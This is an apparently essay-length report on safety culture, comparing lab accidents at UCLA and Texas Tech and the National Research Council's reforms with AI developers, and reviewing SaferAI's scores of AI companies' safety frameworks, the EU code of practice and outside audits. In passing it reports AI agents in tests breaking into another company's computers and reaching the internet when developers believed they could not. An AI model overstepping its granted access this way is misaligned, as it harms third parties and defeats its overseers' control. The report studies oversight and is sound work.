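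Defenders of deployment can answer that large failures usually have smaller versions. A model that ignores a restriction in order to finish a minor task gives some warning that a stronger model might do so for a major one. This answer is reasonable as long as the small failures appear first and somebody acts on them. A blog post, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but predicts that new abilities will arrive in jumps, so precautions may stop working just when failures become more dangerous. It concludes that the policy is good only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. The GPT-2 plan met this standard in a modest way, because OpenAI said in advance what kinds of findings might keep it from releasing the largest model.

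### Resilience outside the developer

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that forecasts of catastrophe are too uncertain to justify drastic restrictions, and that governments should prefer measures that help whether or not the forecasts are right. They call this resilience, much in Wildavsky's sense. It includes fixing software flaws faster, defending against biological threats whatever their source, and keeping knowledge of AI widespread. They warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

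Building resilience works well against misuse, because the same defenses stop attackers who use a rival's model or no model at all. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, which is some evidence for defenses that don't depend on the developer. But resilience takes time to build. If a new model can find flaws in hospital software today and hospitals need six months to install the repairs, attackers with access to the model can exploit the flaws in the meantime.

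A developer can shorten that gap by choosing who gets a model first. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but a developer can also stage a release by recipient, and the 2025 statement mentions limiting a risky model to trusted users. If those users maintain widely used software, they can start repairs before anyone else has the model. But to choose them, the developer first has to work out what the model could damage and who could prevent it, which is most of the first step of a hazard analysis.

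## University chemistry laboratories: safety culture in exploratory research

Academic chemists have spent more than a decade trying to bring safety culture into open-ended research. Two accidents at American universities, about a year apart, prompted the effort. In both, researchers had scaled up a reaction that had caused no problems in smaller amounts.

### The fire at UCLA

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to draw up tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. The plunger came out of the barrel, and the liquid ignited and set her clothes on fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

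Kemsley (2009), in *Learning From UCLA*, reconstructed the experiment from public records. Sangji had done the reaction once before, in October, and was now tripling the scale. She needed about 160 milliliters of the liquid and was drawing roughly 50 at a time into a 60-milliliter plastic syringe. The manufacturer recommends a syringe with twice the capacity of the volume being drawn. For more than 50 milliliters, it recommends using gas pressure to push the liquid through a double-ended needle instead.

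The state's investigator concluded that Sangji had not had the training she needed (Baudendistel, 2009, *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*). Her supervisor, the chemistry professor Patrick Harran, said that a senior researcher had trained her, but that researcher did not follow the manufacturer's procedure himself. Harran said that people in his field pass such knowledge from one generation to the next, and called it "lore".

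Two months before the fire, a university inspection found people in Harran's laboratory working without protective clothing. Harran asked to postpone the follow-up meeting until his group moved to its permanent rooms, and the safety officer agreed. The group moved in January, after the fire. Two other UCLA researchers without lab coats had also suffered burns, one of them a week before Sangji. According to Baudendistel, the university accepted such lapses as "part of the culture". Harran said he had encouraged his staff to wear lab coats. The state fined UCLA $31,875, and prosecutors charged Harran under California's labor law. The case against him was settled in 2014 without a trial.

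Sangji had spent the previous summer at a company, Norac Pharma. Its records show that she watched her supervisor do each new experiment, then repeated it with the supervisor present, and that she never worked in the laboratory without more experienced chemists there. The company issued her five lab coats. It did not give her any chemicals that ignite in air, so her work there was less dangerous than her university work, but she was supervised more closely.

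### The explosion at Texas Tech

On January 7, 2010, Preston Brown, a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech University, lost three fingers when an explosive compound he was stirring detonated. He and a first-year student were making it for a government-funded project on detecting explosives. Their professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but the students made about 10 grams.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the professors had told some students about the limit and assumed they would pass it on. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit, and they thought 200 or 300 milligrams would be acceptable. Brown and his colleague made the larger batch because they needed enough material for all their tests and worried that several small batches might differ from one another. They had found that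 small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and they assumed the same would be true of 10 grams.

The same research groups had received two warnings about three years earlier. In one, a reaction began to bang loudly and the student ran away. The groups concluded that a student should stay nearby to inform the emergency crew, but nobody asked why she had started the reaction without a hazard analysis. In the other, a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. When the professor heard this at a group meeting, he immediately divided the material into smaller, safer portions, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups.

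Brown saw the professor do this, but seeing the near miss evidently did not teach him the limit. Students who joined later had no written account to learn from.

A labmate had also told Brown that his batches were too large, but apparently did not tell the professors. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) reports that Brown had been making batches of one to five grams since the previous June, and quotes a chemist at another university who thought the students grew complacent because nothing had gone wrong. That resembles normalization of deviance, although the limit on batch size was a weak standard because few students had heard of it.

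Texas Tech's inspectors often found safety violations in its 118 chemistry laboratories, but professors often did nothing about them. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them. The board compared the chemistry department to a set of fiefdoms. The safety office had no power to close a laboratory. It was part of the university's facilities department and did not report directly to anyone with authority over professors.

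### What *Safe Science* proposed

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, made the main attempt to turn these lessons into a program with its report *Safe Science* (2014). The report defines safety culture much as the nuclear industry does, but accepts that researchers cannot always predict what a new reaction will do and that removing all risk is impossible.

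It therefore sets three aims for researchers: to identify and reduce the hazards they can foresee, to take general precautions against those they can't, and to be ready to limit the harm when something goes wrong. Sangji's accident involved failures of all three. The bottle's label warned that the liquid could ignite in air, and a fire-resistant coat would have helped however the fire had started. The room had a safety shower, but neither Sangji nor the two researchers who came to help her thought to use it.

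The council attributes the problem largely to the way universities organize research. A principal investigator, the professor who leads a laboratory, raises the money, chooses the work and answers to nobody day to day about safety. The council compares these professors to small business owners and the university to the city around them. Some professors think inspections and rules slow research and violate academic freedom. Department heads could intervene, but they usually serve for three to five years and then return to being colleagues of the professors they would have had to discipline.

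Graduate students and junior staff depend on one professor for both their income and their careers, so they may be reluctant to raise safety concerns. They are also often inexperienced, and they leave after a few years, so the laboratory loses what they have learned.

One of the council's nine recommendations is that researchers write a hazard analysis in their laboratory notebooks before each experiment. At Texas Tech, researchers might have asked in an entry what would happen if the wet powder dried out, or if a large batch behaved differently from a small one. Either question would have been a reason to make less of the powder. This kind of analysis takes far less work than STPA, and researchers do it in the notebook where they already plan their experiments.

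The notebook only helps if people use it properly. Kemsley found that Brown had filled 14 pages in the four months before the explosion, some of them with seminar notes. The students also did not have to show their notebooks to anyone before starting work.

The council also wanted a national system for anonymous reports of accidents and near misses, linked to the scientific literature so that a chemist planning a reaction could find out what had gone wrong with it before. It asked universities to consider professors' support for safety when deciding promotion, tenure and pay. This follows INSAG's advice against rewarding output alone, and would most affect the people with the most power over a laboratory.

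### Whether practice changed

Two years after *Safe Science*, *Ingredients for a Positive Safety Culture* (2016) reviewed the previous 12 months and concluded that academic chemistry "still has a major safety problem". Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found no evidence of fundamental change in the decade after Sangji's death. There was still no central database of accidents. They knew of no professor who had lost a job or a grant over a poor safety record, though others had repeatedly proposed such penalties.

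Since 2017, the American Chemical Society has required papers in its journals to warn of hazards "as appropriate". In an earlier study, researchers searched published articles for 11 dangerous compounds, including tert-butyllithium. They found 107 mentions, and only one article gave any caution.

Ménard and Trant report discouraging figures on daily habits. In a survey by Imke Schröder and colleagues, 18 percent of academic researchers said they assessed risks before an experiment, compared with 36 percent in government and 43 percent in industry. In other surveys, between 25 and 38 percent of laboratory staff had been in an accident they did not report to their supervisor.

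However, Schröder's comparison, published in 2016, can't show whether *Safe Science* worked, because it used a survey from 2012. Almost 2,400 people responded, mostly academics. According to Lab Manager's *Closing the Gap Between Industrial and Laboratory Safety Practices*, 85 percent agreed that their laboratory had taken appropriate safety measures, but only 46 percent wore a lab coat whenever their work required one.

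More recent results are better, but they come from a small group. *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues, 2022) reports on a questionnaire sent to about 150 academic laboratories at five universities in 2019 and 2020, which received 31 responses. About 90 percent of respondents had written procedures for hazardous work, and about 70 percent had a standard safety review for new or modified equipment. Only about half knew of a database of incidents in their department. The questionnaire went to the professors in charge, and those who care about safety were probably more likely to return it. Schröder had instead asked researchers about their own practices, so the higher figures don't establish that practice has improved.

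One encouraging example of near-miss reporting comes from the University of Virginia's chemical engineering department. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* describes how the department hired a retired oil and gas executive, put a reporting button on its website and posted codes in laboratories that researchers could scan to report an incident. The department used to receive about three reports a year and now receives three to five a month. Accidents presumably did not become more than ten times as common, so most of the increase must come from increased reporting. The department had started a safety program about 30 years earlier, but it weakened as the professors who supported it retired.

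None of this shows that the reforms prevent injuries. Ménard and Trant complain that studies of safety programs seldom have control groups and don't measure accidents. One study of training for undergraduates found that it improved their knowledge and attitudes but not their behavior, so better answers on a safety culture questionnaire may not mean that people work more safely. Kansas State University cites survey figures in which 90 percent of academic respondents felt safe in the laboratory and 45 percent had been injured there, so at least 35 percent felt safe despite having been injured.

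### The claim that universities are 11 times as dangerous

In 2013 three industry executives wrote in *Chemical & Engineering News* that government statistics showed researchers were 11 times as likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory as in an industrial one. *Lab Manager* and others repeated the figure for years.

The figure compares injury rates across whole workforces, not just in laboratories. Backus (2016), in *Source of the OSHA statement*, recalls learning from the lead author, William Banholzer of Dow Chemical, that he had divided the injury rate for the whole American college sector by Dow's. The college rate includes groundskeepers and dining hall staff, and Dow had an unusually good record even for its industry. Backus pointed out that, by the same method, two of the companies behind the letter would have laboratories three to five times as dangerous as Dow's. Chemjobber (2016),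 in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates specifically*, reproduces the note in which the magazine called the claim inaccurate three years later.

Injury figures can understate the danger of academic laboratories as well as overstate it. Banholzer replied that most universities leave students out of their injury figures, which would make academic laboratories look safer than they are. Backus's university, Washington University in St. Louis, had fewer injuries in its laboratories than across the campus as a whole. An older estimate, that academic laboratories have 10 to 100 times as many accidents, comes from one safety specialist's surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s.

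Even simple incident counts are doubtful. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gathered information on 120 university laboratory incidents from 2001 to 2011, but AIChE gives the same total for 2001 to 2018, although serious accidents continued after 2011. Nobody knows the ratio of academic to industrial injuries. There is better evidence that industrial chemists take more precautions than academic chemists, but it is mostly self-reported, and fewer than half of the industrial chemists reported assessing risks either.

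### Chemists and AI researchers

Chemists have a personal reason to be careful, because the substances they handle can injure them, as happened to Sangji and Brown. The National Research Council relies on this motive when it asks junior researchers, who have the most at stake, to lead on safety. The motive did not stop Brown from taking off his goggles. AI researchers have even less of this protection, because they are not the ones harmed when their agents break into another company's computers.

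Universities already use committees to review research that endangers other people. Texas Tech's funding agreement required committees to approve experiments on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA in advance, but not experiments with explosives. After the accident, the university extended its biosafety committee's reviews to explosives. A committee like this, with some members from outside the organization, is probably a better model for overseeing dangerous AI tests than a chemist's concern for her own safety.

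Chemical hazards are also easier to recognize. The tert-butyllithium bottle had a printed warning, but a new AI model's hazards can't be labeled until somebody has tested it. AI developers therefore have to put more of their effort into the council's second and third aims, precautions against the unforeseen and readiness to respond.

A limit on quantity is one such precaution, because a few milligrams of explosive can't do much damage even if the chemist has misjudged it. After the Texas Tech accident, a review board for the research program set a maximum of 500 milligrams, an amount that the Navy had determined could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose a limit of 50 milligrams. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on what it can access. This is harder to check than the weight of a powder, and a developer may wrongly believe that an agent has no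 internet connection, as Anthropic did in 2026.

The pace of work makes the notebook rule very hard for AI developers to copy. A chemist can write a paragraph about each reaction, but an AI developer's tests can involve many thousands of runs. A developer could write one analysis for all runs that use the same model, tools and network access, and require a new one whenever any of these changed. Unlike a paper notebook, the software that starts the runs could enforce this. The chemical industry has a similar rule, called management of change, under which an experienced engineer approves any departure from a safety requirement.

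However, industry's more elaborate methods may not suit research. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduces a chart from a standard industrial handbook that covers seven ways of analyzing hazards. The handbook recommends all seven for modifying an existing plant, but only three fairly loose ones, such as asking "what if", for research and development. Those three do not include the industry's best-known detailed technique, in which analysts consider each way a process could depart from its design. Early research may not yet have a settled design.

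AI developers differ from universities most in how much authority their leaders have. A company's chief executive can order every team to stop, and no researcher can refuse on grounds of academic freedom. Several of the council's remedies should therefore be easier to impose at a developer than in a chemistry department, although the chief executive can also overrule the safety staff.

Putting safety staff under a research leader can help at a university but may weaken safety at an AI developer. Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls some of the professors' funding but does not run their experiments. In 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader who was responsible for the work they were supposed to check.

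Laboratories that develop explosives may be the closest precedent for frontier AI developers, because their staff also make things whose behavior nobody knows yet. Kemsley reports that one chemist at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, could not make more than half a gram at a time, even in a building designed for such work. A researcher writes up a proposed reaction, and a second approved worker reviews it for safety. Newcomers start with well-understood, less sensitive explosives and move on only when they have shown skill and respect for the material.

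An AI developer could likewise let only experienced staff run tests with a model's safeguards switched off, and have a second person review each plan. Someone reviewing a plan for work with an explosive can draw on decades of work with related compounds, but few people have more than a couple of years' experience with AI agents that can break into computers, and much of that experience is with weaker models.

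## Rating AI companies' risk culture from their published documents

People who want to judge an AI developer's safety culture usually have to read what the company publishes, whereas a university safety inspector can walk into a chemistry laboratory and see who is wearing a lab coat. The most important document is the company's safety framework, a policy describing how it will find and limit catastrophic risks from its models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve had done so when the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks in a December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

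### What earned points

SaferAI used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Three of them concern culture. For leadership commitment, or "tone from the top", a framework had to make clear that the company was strongly committed to managing its models' risks. For risk culture, it had to include either a promise to build such a culture or some of the usual components, such as risk training and safety drills. For speaking up, SaferAI looked for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees report violations.

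The possible scores were 0 (no mention), 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 (exemplary treatment). One researcher scored the governance criteria, which include culture, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies. A firm promise scored higher than wording such as "we may consider".

The chipmaker Nvidia got the highest score for risk culture, 75 percent, partly for a passage about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers". Nvidia also promised regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50 percent for compulsory training in information security. xAI got 50 percent on leadership commitment, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models".

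| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 33 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 24 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 10 | 75 | 18 |
| Amazon | 50 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 16 |
| Nvidia | 25 | 75 | 10 | 16 |
| Magic | 25 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
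| Naver | 25 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cohere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture, including four that scored zero. On speaking up, four companies scored at least 75 percent and seven scored 10 percent or lower. Anthropic scored 90 percent because it has a channel for anonymous reports, allows complaints about the officer who receives those reports to go to the board, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not include a promise against retaliation.

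The three culture criteria are worth only 2.5 points out of 100 overall, because they make up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total.

### Good documents and good conduct

SaferAI acknowledges that a company's documents may understate or overstate what it does, and that outsiders can't tell which without independent audits. xAI's culture scores average 58 percent, second only to Anthropic's 63. Yet xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, even though it had committed to sharing such results.

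Google DeepMind may be doing more than its published framework describes. An earlier version named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. In a 2025 revision, the company replaced the names with "appropriate governance function" and lost points for it, though the councils may well have kept meeting. Raters who consider other evidence also rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

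A company could raise its culture score by rewriting its framework, without changing its culture. Combining the best score on each of the three criteria gives 72 percent, about four times the median, so an average company could reach that score by copying passages from Nvidia and Anthropic. SaferAI treats such gaps as evidence that stronger commitments are feasible, which is a fair inference about commitments but not about culture. SaferAI also suggests that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, which might help explain Nvidia's lead. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

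The law may encourage companies to promise less. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to hold safety drills but leave them out of its framework, and SaferAI would then give the company no credit for them. SaferAI responds that frameworks are supposed to expose companies to this kind of accountability.

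The scores are based on documents from 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after scoring closed. SB 53 made anonymous reporting channels compulsory, so frameworks written since then will probably score higher on speaking up, whether or not staff feel freer to speak. A higher rating in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that a company's culture had changed.

### The European code

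The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could cause large-scale harm, and it addresses more than companies' documents. Companies that sign it commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for these risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach". INSAG's standard was stricter because it made safety the overriding priority.

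The code gives seven examples of a healthy culture. Leaders explain the framework to staff, and the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year. People can challenge decisions about risk. Those who assess risk have enough independence and the right incentives to do so without bias. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and someone acts on the reports. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to raise them, and understand the framework.

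Management must also give the people who handle risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly did not get enough of these resources. A company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility by having an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or products. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, which fits poorly with that arrangement, although a company may comply in other ways.

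The survey is the most promising of the seven examples because its answers come from the staff themselves. But an average can hide the answers of the people who matter most. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and 30 of them run its most dangerous tests. If 20 of those 30 are afraid to speak up and everyone else is comfortable, the survey will show that 99 percent of employees are comfortable. Publishing results by team would reveal the problem but make the answers less anonymous.

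The seven items are examples, so a company need not show all of them. The code doesn't specify who should run the surveys, and its publication rules don't cover the results, though companies must keep records of their risk management for the Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is also optional. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show that it complies with the AI Act by other means, and that the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing incidents that autumn, and officials could presumably ask for evidence about culture too.

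### Sending in assessors

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. A regulator would set a maximum risk for each kind of catastrophe, such as a 1 in 100,000 risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and a developer would have to show that its work stayed below it. Its case might have to include evidence of its safety culture or a high enough score on an independent assessment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would require audits of governance practices, overseen by a network of government AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development.

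Wasil and colleagues model their proposal on the IAEA's review teams, groups of international experts who visit a nuclear plant, watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine how the organization has made past decisions. The teams come at the host country's request and advise the plant rather than regulate it. Their advisory role is a problem for the proposal, because people talk more freely to an adviser than to an examiner. If a low score could stop a company from training its next model, every employee with shares in the company would have a reason to praise its culture.

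Observation would also be less informative at an AI developer than at a plant. An assessor in a control room can compare the crew's actions with the written procedure, but a research group may have no written procedure for the week's work, and watching an engineer work at a computer reveals very little.

Records of past decisions are more useful, and AI developers have plenty of them. An assessor could pick 20 serious internal alerts at random and trace who saw each one, how long they took to respond, and whether the work stopped. If the company had mishandled one alert in ten, the chance of finding at least one such case would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. At OpenAI, such a sample might have included the alert of June 27, 2026, after which the evaluation kept running.

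METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer, which shows that a developer can let outsiders read sensitive records. But they were there to investigate how AI agents had behaved, not to assess the company's safety culture. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and NASA would probably have passed a review like that before the Challenger disaster.

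### Culture is not a component

Assessments like these imply that a company with a low score could add whatever was missing. Kroll and colleagues think this is a misunderstanding of culture. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed. In their view, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry them out. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

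They still recommend a number of practices:

- Give some people the job of imagining the worst and questioning claims that a system is safe.
- Keep records that let an investigator trace a system's behavior back to the decisions behind it.
- Make it safe to admit mistakes, and build teams varied enough to notice different hazards.
- Involve outsiders whom the system may affect.
- Rehearse failure, for instance with a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why.

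Any of these can become a formality. In experiments, devil's advocates had little effect when the rest of the group knew they were only playing a role. Documentation can turn into what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A study of the American AI industry found that companies mostly consulted outsiders late in development and were mainly interested in commercially useful concerns.

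Their example of Silicon Valley Bank shows how rating organizations from documents can mislead. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would threaten the bank's bond holdings, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. A rater who checked whether the bank had a risk department and ran stress tests could have given it the top score for both.

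### Requiring the practices anyway

Some practices work whatever people believe. A drill teaches an engineer how to shut down a training run even if the engineer thinks drills are a waste of time. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after the most severe alerts applies whether or not responders are worried. The study of undergraduates' safety training suggested that beliefs may not be the right thing to check.

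INSAG accepted that attitudes are intangible but thought they had visible effects, and wrote its long list of questions to help people look for them. A written requirement also gives employees something to cite when a manager ignores it. Kroll and colleagues grant that test results and audit findings can serve as evidence for a whistleblower, even where leaders routinely launch products that fail the tests. They also argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside pressure is necessary, including regulation, and a regulator can enforce only what it can observe.

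Kroll and colleagues' warning about rituals is therefore a reason to choose required practices carefully, but some should still be required. The best candidates are practices that are hard to fake. In site reliability engineering, executives can often overrule the agreed limit on failures, but a written review must follow. An assessor can count and read these reviews. An AI developer could keep a similar record of every time it went ahead with a test or release over a safety objection, including who decided and why.

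An empty record could mean either that management had listened to every objection or that nobody had dared to make one. To find out which, an assessor would have to interview the people who run the tests in private, without letting their managers choose who takes part.
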